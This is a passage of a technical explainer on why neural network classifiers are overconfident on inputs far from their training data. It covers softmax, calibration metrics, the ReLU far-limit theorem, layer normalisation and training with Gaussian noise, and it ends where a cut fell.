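# Smoothed class probabilities and the overconfidence of classifiers away from their training data

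## Overconfidence and what a classifier should say where it has no data

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A network built to distinguish ten kinds of object must divide its probability among those ten even when the image shows an eleventh. A fairly even split would be reasonable then, but neural networks often put most of the probability on one class. Researchers call this overconfidence.

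In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measure how confident an image classifier is on images that belong to none of its classes. They trained a ResNet, a standard deep architecture for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck. The network misclassified 8.87% of the test photographs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it gave its top class an average probability of 0.80, where an even split would give 0.10. On blurred random noise the average was 0.825. The network was this overconfident even though its training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence.

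### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities for an input $x$ are the class posterior, written $p(y|x)$, and the largest is the confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence predictions to the exponential in the softmax, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially.

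Training encourages large logits. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for an example whose true class is $y$. A correct prediction at 0.67 has a loss of 0.41, and the same prediction at 0.87 has a loss of only 0.14. So the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason why larger networks tend to be overconfident even on their own test data, not just on unusual inputs.

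The in-distribution is the distribution that the task's own inputs come from, and an out-distribution is one whose inputs do not belong to the task. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting such inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call a distribution an out-distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region contains at least that share of its probability and none of the in-distribution's. They apply this definition to inputs and labels together, so a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution for a classifier of dogs because the label still applies.

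They divide out-distributions into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other kinds of objects. The far group contains textures, scenes and digits, including the house numbers in SVHN. The grouping is based on content, not measured distance, and need not match where a given network is less confident. Hein and colleagues' network had a mean confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100, somewhat lower than on SVHN, which is supposed to be easier to recognize as out-of-distribution.

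### Three measures, and why one of them can mislead

The mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set. If three images receive confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the MMC is 0.6. On an out-distribution, the MMC should be low, and its minimum is $1/K$.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly drawn in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a randomly drawn out-distribution input, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three in-distribution images receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two out-distribution images receive 0.90 and 0.60. The in-distribution image has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

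Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, if one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

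AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be high even when a classifier is overconfident on strange images. If the task images above had scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the strange ones 0.96 and 0.95, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though the MMC on the strange images would be 0.955. Real networks come close to this.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Mean confidence on the strange inputs | Source |
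|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Uniform noise | 0.99 | 0.83 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 0.95 | 0.87 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.73 | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.85 | 0.80 | Hein and colleagues |

Good ranking is common. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results, including three AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92 for CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN. Ranking is enough for someone who can set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it, though the threshold may still be a poor filter. In the opening example, a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also let through 78% of the house numbers. A high AUROC is of little help to someone who uses the probability itself in a decision when that probability is 0.83 on static.

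ECE has different weaknesses. Researchers normally compute it on in-distribution test data, and Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) note in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that outliers hardly affect calibration scores over a whole test set. A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. With ten equally common classes, a predictor that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time, which matches its confidence. On house numbers alone, where every predicted label is wrong, the ECE would equal the MMC.

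### Where the data leave the answer open

In calling classifiers "overconfident on house numbers", we have so far assumed that a better prediction exists, but the training data do not supply that standard. The true class posterior is $p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$, which is 0/0 where the input density $p(x)$ is zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that conditional distributions are well defined only "almost everywhere", which leaves out sets of probability zero. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) adds that one may set the conditional density arbitrarily where the formula breaks down.

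Minimising expected cross-entropy does not constrain a classifier's predictions on inputs that never occur. Guo and colleagues note that only the true class posterior minimises this loss in expectation, but the expectation is taken over inputs that do occur. Two classifiers that agree on those inputs and disagree everywhere else have the same expected loss, and more data from the same distribution will not distinguish them.

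In a one-dimensional example from *Local Support Learning* (2026), the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier is trained to tell them from artificial points between 2 and 3. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two sets without error. But there are no artificial points below 0 to rule out that region, so if inputs can range from −10 to 10, every one of these classifiers also accepts the whole interval from −10 to 0, which is ten times as long as the one that holds the data.

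The designer can therefore choose what a classifier returns away from its training data, or leave it to the architecture and the optimiser.

**The case for a uniform prediction.** Liu and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The classifier commits to a prediction at a point outside the data, and an imagined opponent then picks the true class probabilities there without any constraint. The classifier aims to minimize its worst-case loss. Their result covers a broad family of losses, but the reasoning is easiest to see with cross-entropy. The opponent maximizes this loss by making the true class the one with the lowest predicted probability, so the worst-case loss is $-\log(\min_k p_k)$. Since $K$ probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all exceed $1/K$, this is at least $\log K$, and only the uniform prediction, $1/K$ for every class, attains it. With ten classes, the uniform prediction has a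 loss of 2.30 whichever class is true. A prediction of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others has a loss of 0.09 if it is right and 4.61 if it is wrong.

Over all inputs, the best strategy in this game is a mixture:

$$p(y|x) = w(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y|x) + \bigl(1-w(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the class posterior learned from the data and $w(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the task. If there are ten classes, the learned posterior gives one of them 0.9, and $w(x)$ is 0.5, the mixture gives that class 0.5. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, had already built a classifier on the same formula. They gave a simpler reason for the uniform part, that out-of-distribution inputs are usually unrelated to the task, and they observed that the mixing lowers the confidence without changing which class is most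 probable.

This argument depends heavily on the opponent. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that the uniform answer assumes an adversarial world in which confusing any two classes is a serious error. When the unfamiliar object is a pickup truck and "truck" is on the list, leaning towards "truck" is sensible. The argument also doesn't explain how to calculate $w(x)$, which is the hard part in practice. SNGP, the method Liu and colleagues propose, tries to provide it by making the network's uncertainty grow with distance from the training data.

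Someone who distrusts worst-case reasoning might prefer a classifier that, where it has no data, falls back on how common each class was in training. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) define their target as the true class posterior on task inputs and the overall class probabilities $P(Y=k)$ everywhere else. (In prose they ask for a uniform posterior, which is the same only if the classes are equally common.) The class frequencies are also the constant prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy, so a classifier that had to ignore its input would return them.

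The two defaults differ when the classes are unbalanced. Consider a screening test trained on 95% healthy and 5% ill patients. For a corrupted scan, the class-frequency rule assigns "healthy" a probability of 0.95, while the uniform rule assigns it 0.5. If corrupted scans come from the same mix of patients, the class-frequency rule has a much lower average cross-entropy, 0.20 against 0.69, but for a patient who is ill its cross-entropy is 3.00. Which default is better therefore depends on whether the training proportions still hold among inputs unlike the training data, and we can't determine that from the training data either. The screening test's 0.95 also looks just like a real diagnosis, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) observes that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a wildly wrong output.

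Some networks' predictions move towards the class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs without being trained to. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that predictions moved closer to the best prediction that ignores the input as test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training inputs. They attribute this to internal features that shrink on unfamiliar inputs, leaving the network's fixed bias terms to determine the output. They tested familiar classes in altered form, such as sketches or corrupted photographs, and the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to mislead the network.

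That finding is mostly consistent with the house-number results, because confidence can move in the right direction and still leave a classifier badly overconfident. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 0.949 on its own test images to 0.800 on SVHN, less than a fifth of the way to the 0.100 of a uniform prediction.

**A few examples nearby.** Most inputs are neither surrounded by training data nor wholly cut off from it, and a default has to give way gradually as evidence accumulates. Grefsrud and colleagues work through the simplest version, with two classes and no input features. After $N$ observations, $s$ of them from class 1, the estimated probability of class 1 is

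$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards 0.5. With $\alpha = 0$ a single observation of class 1 produces a probability of 1, which is absurd. With $\alpha = 1$ it produces 2/3, and a hundred observations out of a hundred produce 0.99. The pull makes the estimate slightly biased, hence never perfectly calibrated, but the bias matters only where data are scarce, and there it is welcome. Neural networks do not reliably behave this way. On three synthetic two-class problems, all six methods that they tested were reasonably well calibrated, yet none of the four based on neural networks consistently became more uncertain away from the data.

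### Two kinds of smoothing, three regions

A class posterior that changes gradually around each training point is a smoothed posterior, and the term covers two quite different constructions. One averages the class probabilities over random noise added to the input:

$$\bar p(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[p(y|x+\delta)\bigr]$$

The other fades to uniform as the input leaves the data, as in the mixture with $w(x)$ above.

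Averaging over noise softens the boundary between classes but doesn't account for the absence of data. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, the training data lie between −3 and 3, and the probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 1 turns the jump into a gradual rise, with a probability of 0.5 at zero, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. At 10, far outside the training data, the average is practically 1 because every nearby point has the same label. A posterior that fades to uniform away from the data would be near 0.5 there.

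Claims about confidence can therefore concern three regions, and evidence from one does not carry over to the others. The first region is close to the data and contains training images with small changes, such as faint noise. The second contains unfamiliar natural inputs, which are real images from elsewhere with similar or very different content, such as CIFAR-100 images or house numbers for a CIFAR-10 network. The third is a mathematical limit, approached by multiplying an input by ever larger numbers. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common family, tends to 1 in almost every direction in this limit. Photographs never get there, since their pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so a classifier could return a uniform prediction at infinity and still give house numbers a mean confidence of 0.80.

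## Why ReLU networks grow more certain with distance

The proof that confidence tends to 1 in this limit uses simple geometry. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of fixed numbers called biases, and applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, to each result. A hidden unit is therefore either on, and outputs the result unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. The last layer, which produces the logits, has weights and biases but no ReLU.

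### Finitely many flat pieces

As long as the same units stay on, every layer only multiplies and adds, and the whole chain collapses into a single step:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of logits, $V$ is a matrix with one row per class, and $a$ is a vector of constants. Functions of this form are affine. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, because each unit contributes one linear inequality. Some polytopes extend to infinity. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite, though it can be very large.

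A ReLU network is thus piecewise affine. Hein and colleagues note that convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also preserves it.

A simple example is a network with one input $x$ and two classes, whose logits are $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. It has two polytopes, the positive and negative halves of the line. The logits are $x$ and 0 on the positive half, and 0 and $-x$ on the negative half.

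### From a ray to certainty

Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every input $x$, a ReLU network's probability for one of the classes at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it can't return. Since there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this final polytope an "outer linear region".

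In that last polytope the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class for which $v_k \cdot x$ is largest. Its lead over another class $l$ is

$$z_{k^*} - z_l = \alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so every lead eventually grows linearly. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{k^*}}$ gives

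$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{-(z_{k^*}-z_l)}}$$

Each term in the sum shrinks to zero, and the probability tends to 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no polytope's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Ties can then occur only when $x$ lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes. Together these have zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost every" input. Along a ray that follows the boundary between two classes, confidence can stay at 0.5 at any distance.

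The assumption can fail for a whole region. If the only hidden units were $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, both would output zero for every negative $x$, so the confidence there would be constant. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine such ties in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and they leave open how training could enforce them.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves the same limit when only one feature of the input grows, a more natural case for a table of patient measurements with one extreme value. The proof needs a somewhat stronger condition, that the final polytope's $V$ has no zero entries and that its column for the growing feature has no duplicates. In a two-dimensional synthetic example, $V$ had a zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in a single polytope.

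The analysis also covers ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. If every member meets the corresponding conditions, the ensemble's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as the input moves farther from the training data. For example, if three of five networks come to assign nearly all probability to one class and two to another, their disagreement lowers the average confidence to about 0.6, but it doesn't keep falling with distance.

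### Why a temperature does not help

In the one-dimensional example, the confidence is 0.731 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=10$. If all the training data lay between −3 and 3, the second prediction would be nearly certain even though its input was at least 7 away from every training example.

The usual fix for overconfidence on ordinary test data is temperature scaling, studied by Guo and colleagues, which divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. With $T=10$ the confidence at $x=10$ falls to 0.731, but at $x=100$ it is 0.99995 again. Any finite temperature divides the slope of the lead by $T$ but leaves it positive, so the network still becomes certain, only farther away. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far enough away pass any threshold below 1.

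Retraining is limited in the same way, because the theorem holds for any weights that meet its condition. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers. On a synthetic two-class problem, the network's confidence first fell away from the data, then rose again farther out.

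### How far is far?

The theorem does not give the rate at which confidence grows as an input is scaled up. A network whose leads grow slowly might need a very large factor to become certain, and the result would then matter little in practice. Hein and colleagues measured the factor for normally trained networks. They generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise, multiplied each by an increasing $\alpha$, and recorded the smallest $\alpha$ at which the confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped the enlarged images back to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1 and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

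| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These factors are small. The MNIST network typically became certain when the brightest pixels were only 1.5 times the maximum brightness of a valid image. Networks that the same researchers had trained to have low confidence on noise also became certain eventually.

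The theorem does not predict the network's confidence on clipped images, because it describes a limit along a ray and clipping moves an image off its ray. At a factor of 8.1, every pixel value above about 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum. The result is a very bright image with dark specks, which is still a valid input, and the network is almost always confident about it. Scaling and clipping is therefore an easy way to find confident errors among valid images.

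### What the limit leaves unexplained

Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph with even one fully white pixel can't be multiplied by a factor greater than one, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* goes further and argues that the intuition behind the theorem is misleading. Scaling up a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier when the input has one or two features, but an odd way when it has hundreds of pixels. It is debatable whether a handwritten digit with brighter ink counts as out-of-distribution at all.

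The same paper tries to estimate how much two possible causes contribute to poor detection of unfamiliar images. The first is extrapolation, in which the network maps an unfamiliar image to a region of its last hidden layer where the softmax is even more confident than on training data. The second is feature overlap, in which the network maps the image to the same region as training images, so no score computed from that layer could tell them apart. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a density to the training images' features and used it in place of the softmax score. They attributed the gain in AUROC to extrapolation and the remaining shortfall from 100% to overlap.

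Averaged over five training sets, extrapolation accounted for 4.2 points of lost AUROC and feature overlap for 7.4. Overlap accounted for more of the loss on CIFAR-10 (10.7 points, against 3.6 for extrapolation), but extrapolation accounted for more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes (9.7 points, against 1.5 for overlap). The method is biased in both directions, because the extrapolation figure includes the effect of task classes that overlap with each other, and the overlap figure includes the effect of any flaw in the fitted density. AUROC also measures only ranking, so the split doesn't explain why the confidence itself is so high.

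The network's internal features give more direct evidence that unfamiliar images do not act like magnified ones. These features generally grow without limit along the theorem's rays, but Kang and colleagues found that they shrink on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers traced the shrinking to the later layers, where rotated digits and noisy photographs produced features that lay increasingly outside the directions to which the weights respond most. The two results don't conflict, because Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1.

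### Smooth activations

Many current networks use activations other than ReLU. In 2020 Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. According to *Exactness at Inference*, the extension is not automatic, and the behavior of a single GELU unit is misleading. The unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but a trained GELU network in the same paper diverged in both directions.

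Suppose we replace every ReLU with GELU in a network without normalisation or attention, and keep the weights. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, so each first-layer output shifts by at most that much. The next layer multiplies these shifts by fixed weights and adds at most another 0.17 per unit. The same holds for each later layer, so the logits shift by no more than a constant that is the same for every input. Where the ReLU network's confidence tends to 1, the lead of its largest logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$. This lead still grows without bound after a bounded shift, so the GELU network's confidence also tends to 1.

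Sigmoid and tanh units behave differently because their outputs can't exceed 1 in absolute value, which also bounds the logits. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any architecture, confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if the leading logit's margin over every other logit grows without bound. Confidence therefore can't tend to 1 when the logits are bounded.

They don't rule out high confidence. If $K$ logits all lie between $-B$ and $B$, the confidence can still reach

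$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-2B}}$$

For ten classes and $B=5$ this is 0.9996.

### Normalisation and transformers

Layer normalisation, or layer norm, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. This cancels the growth along a ray, so Rashid and colleagues conclude that confidence does not tend to 1 in networks where the logits follow a layer norm. Batch normalisation does not cancel the growth, because it rescales by statistics of the training data. This keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily far from it.

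In the one-dimensional example, layer norm stops the confidence from rising with distance but doesn't make it fall towards 0.5. For any positive $x$, layer norm turns the two values $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ into 1 and −1, so the confidence is 0.881 whether $x$ is 1, 10 or 1,000,000. If the final layer then multiplies by 5, the confidence is 0.99995 at all of these points.

A bound of this kind depends on the weights that follow the layer norm, and training could make these very large. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without layer norm, there is always some finite training set for which the average output, taken over random initialisations, grows without bound. With one layer norm anywhere in the network, the average output stays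 bounded for every training set. They also show that other weights can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights.

The experiments use ordinary finite networks. On one-dimensional curves, a ReLU network continued its last trend in a straight line, while versions with a layer norm soon levelled off. In networks trained on small proteins to predict a structural measure, layer norm raised the share of variance explained on larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50, but made little difference on proteins of the size seen in training. These results concern numerical predictions. A classifier with bounded logits can still have any confidence short of 1. The researchers do not claim that layer norm solves extrapolation.

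The 2019 proof doesn't cover transformers, because attention multiplies features by weights that depend on the input, so the result is not piecewise affine. Rashid and colleagues' argument implies that a transformer with a layer norm just before its output layer has bounded logits. Ziomek and colleagues extend their own guarantee, under certain conditions, to architectures with attention that begin with a linear layer followed by a layer norm. For text, the far limit doesn't exist in the same form, because the input is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, and words can't be scaled up. Ulmer and Cinà make the same point about categorical features in general. For text, the evidence comes from experiments. Kang and colleagues, for example, also found their drift towards the class frequencies in DistilBERT, a small transformer, on product reviews.

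### Changing what grows fastest

Hein and colleagues conclude that only changing the architecture can remove the limit. Networks built from Gaussian bumps, for example, avoid it because every bump fades to zero far from its centre, which makes the prediction uniform.

Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary network and add one more class, for inputs that belong to none of the others. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features of the last hidden layer, plus a constant. The other logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the extra logit eventually exceeds them as the features grow. In the one-dimensional example, an extra logit of $0.1x^2-5$ barely matters at $x=1$, where it is −4.9. At $x=10$ it is 5, while the first class's logit is 10, so the first class still has a probability of 0.993. At $x=20$ the two logits are 35 and 20, and the extra class has nearly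 all the probability.

They prove that, under the same kind of condition on identical rows, the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction for ReLU networks. The classifier still becomes certain with distance, but certain that the input is unfamiliar. The squares determine its behaviour only in the far limit, so the extra class still needs training on a separate collection of outlier images to recognise unfamiliar photographs.

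## What training on Gaussian noise teaches a classifier

A designer can also keep an ordinary network and change its training data, most simply by adding Gaussian noise to every training image while keeping its label. The network then trains on a neighbourhood of each image. In theory, this makes the class posterior change gradually around the data but does not make it fade to uniform beyond them.

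### Each class's share of the bumps

Take $n$ training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$. At each step, training picks one at random, adds independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and keeps the original label. The noisy copies of $x_i$ follow a Gaussian bump centred on it:

$$\phi(x-x_i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A noisy input at $x$ could have come from any of the examples. Let $A_k(x)$ be the total height at $x$ of the bumps that belong to class $k$. Inputs at $x$ then contribute to the expected cross-entropy in proportion to

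$$-\sum_k A_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, write expected cross-entropy as the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the correct class posterior, which training can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's posterior is from the correct one and is zero only when they agree. For noisy inputs the correct posterior is

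$$p_k(x) = \frac{A_k(x)}{\sum_j A_j(x)}$$

Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs spreads each one into a Gaussian bump. If a network can represent any function and reaches the minimum of the loss, the probability it gives a class at $x$ is the fraction of the bumps' total height at $x$ that comes from that class's training points.

Statisticians call this formula the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derived it for networks trained on noisy inputs with a squared-error loss. The result also holds for cross-entropy, because both losses have the same minimiser when each label is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. At $x$, that minimiser is the average label, which is the vector of class probabilities.

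In *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues derive the same classifier in a more general way, and they warn that zero noise differs from noise that shrinks towards zero. With zero noise, the loss constrains the classifier only at the training points, whereas with any positive noise the bumps cover the whole space, so the formula gives an answer everywhere. As the noise shrinks, that answer approaches the label of the nearest training example.

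Training on noise therefore determines what the classifier predicts where the original data have no examples. How good those predictions are depends on the ratio between the bumps.

### Soft boundaries and a confident far region

Suppose each class has one training point on a line, at +1 and −1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The Gaussian bumps around these points are $\exp(-2(x-1)^2)$ and $\exp(-2(x+1)^2)$. Their ratio is $e^{8x}$, so the log-odds of the class at +1 are $8x$. The probability of that class is 0.69 at $x=0.1$ and 0.9997 at $x=1$. At $x=10$ it is within $10^{-34}$ of 1, although the nearest training point is 18 standard deviations away.

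Both bumps are almost zero at $x=10$, but the class posterior depends only on their ratio. The bump at −1 is smaller by a factor of about $10^{35}$, so the class at +1 gets almost all the probability. The bumps' total height would show that the input is unfamiliar, but the division cancels it.

The same happens with any number of examples in any number of dimensions. For two training points $x_i$ and $x_j$,

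$$\log\frac{\phi(x-x_i)}{\phi(x-x_j)} = \frac{(x_i-x_j)\cdot x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\|x_j\|^2-\|x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The squared length of $x$ cancels, which leaves a linear function of $x$. The difference between two logits in the last polytope of a ReLU network has the same form. Along a ray from the origin, the training point with the largest $x_i \cdot x$ eventually outweighs all the others, so, as in the network, the confidence tends to 1 unless points from different classes tie. The ideal classifier for Gaussian noise is therefore also overconfident in the far limit, so this overconfidence is not just a flaw of the ReLU architecture.

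With stronger noise, the effect appears farther from the training data. In the two-point example the log-odds are $2x/\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ acts like the temperature in temperature scaling. With $\sigma=2$ the confidence at $x=10$ is still 0.993, but at the training point it has fallen to 0.62.

Choosing the noise separately for each example doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data either. Chapelle and colleagues suggest wider bumps where data are sparse, which reduced the error of linear classifiers trained on ten examples from a breast-cancer dataset from 10.8% to 9.6%. But a wide bump falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so the widest bump contributes the most probability density far from the data in every direction. If the noise were 0.5 around +1 and 1 around −1, the class at −1 would get practically all the probability at $x=10$, even though the other training point is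 closer.

Adding a background term that doesn't shrink with distance makes the posterior approach uniform far from the data. The table shows the two-point example with and without a constant of 0.01 added to each bump.

| Input $x$ | Probability of the class at +1, noise only | With a background of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.99 |
| 2 | practically 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | practically 1 | 0.508 |
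| 10 | practically 1 | 0.500 |

Near the training point, the constant barely affects the result because the bump's height is 1. At $x=3$ the nearer bump's height is only 0.0003, so the two constants make up most of the total height and the result is close to an even split. This is the mixture from the opening section, where $w(x)$ is the bumps' share of the total height, about 1.6% at $x=3$.

A designer could produce this background through the training data. If inputs range from −10 to 10, the designer would draw about 14% of the training inputs uniformly from that range and label them at random. Images drawn uniformly are just static, and Meinke and Hein instead fit a background density to a collection of unrelated images.

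*Models Parametric Analysis via Adaptive Kernel Learning* (2025) notes that the estimator also accepts probability vectors as labels. Softening the labels would therefore also change the far limit, capping the confidence far from the training data, though at a level that doesn't fall with distance.

### From the formula to a trained network

A real network has limited capacity and trains on a finite number of noisy copies, so it may not match the formula. Koistinen and Holmstrom compared the two on a problem with four input features and two overlapping classes, where the best possible classifier has an error rate of 11.6%. They trained one small network on the original examples and another on ten times as many noisy copies, and they also applied the formula directly.

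| Training examples | Network without noise | Network with noise | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

The noise-trained network made many fewer errors than the ordinary one and slightly fewer than the formula, so it was not simply reproducing the formula. Its architecture, with only six hidden units, apparently helped as well. Error rates are weak evidence of whether the probabilities match, and the test points came from the same distribution as the training points.

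*Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization* shows that training with weak noise is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss, one that favours smooth functions. Chapelle and colleagues show that in the simplest case, a linear function with squared error, Gaussian noise on the inputs adds exactly the ridge regression penalty, which keeps the weights small. Like weight decay, such a penalty can slow the growth of confidence with distance from the training data but doesn't stop it.

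### Noise in thousands of dimensions

In four dimensions, noisy copies can fill much of the space around the data. Noise behaves differently in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, its expected squared length is $3072 \times 0.25^2 = 192$, so the noisy copy is at a distance of about 13.9 from the original.

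The distance between the image and its noisy copies has a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so nearly all copies lie between 13.3 and 14.4 from the image. The chance that a copy lands at less than half the typical distance is below $10^{-424}$. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) describes high-dimensional Gaussian noise as spread evenly over a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A Gaussian bump is still highest at its centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that in practice no training example falls there.

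Noise training therefore puts examples on thin shells around the training images and leaves the inside of the shells and most of the space outside them empty. Even a hundred noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would give only five million points in 3,072 dimensions. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and the result depends on its architecture and optimiser. For very wide ReLU networks, *On the expected behaviour of noise regularised deep neural networks* (2019) concludes that noise strengthens the bias towards simple functions away from the training points, but a simple function can still give confident predictions there.

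The clean images lie inside the shells, so how a classifier behaves there matters. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap at moderately high noise levels, so a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones correctly. A network trained on noisy images can also misclassify clean ones. Khorasani and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 images of cats, dogs and wild animals, scaled from −1 to 1, with Gaussian noise added, and tested them on clean images of the same kind.

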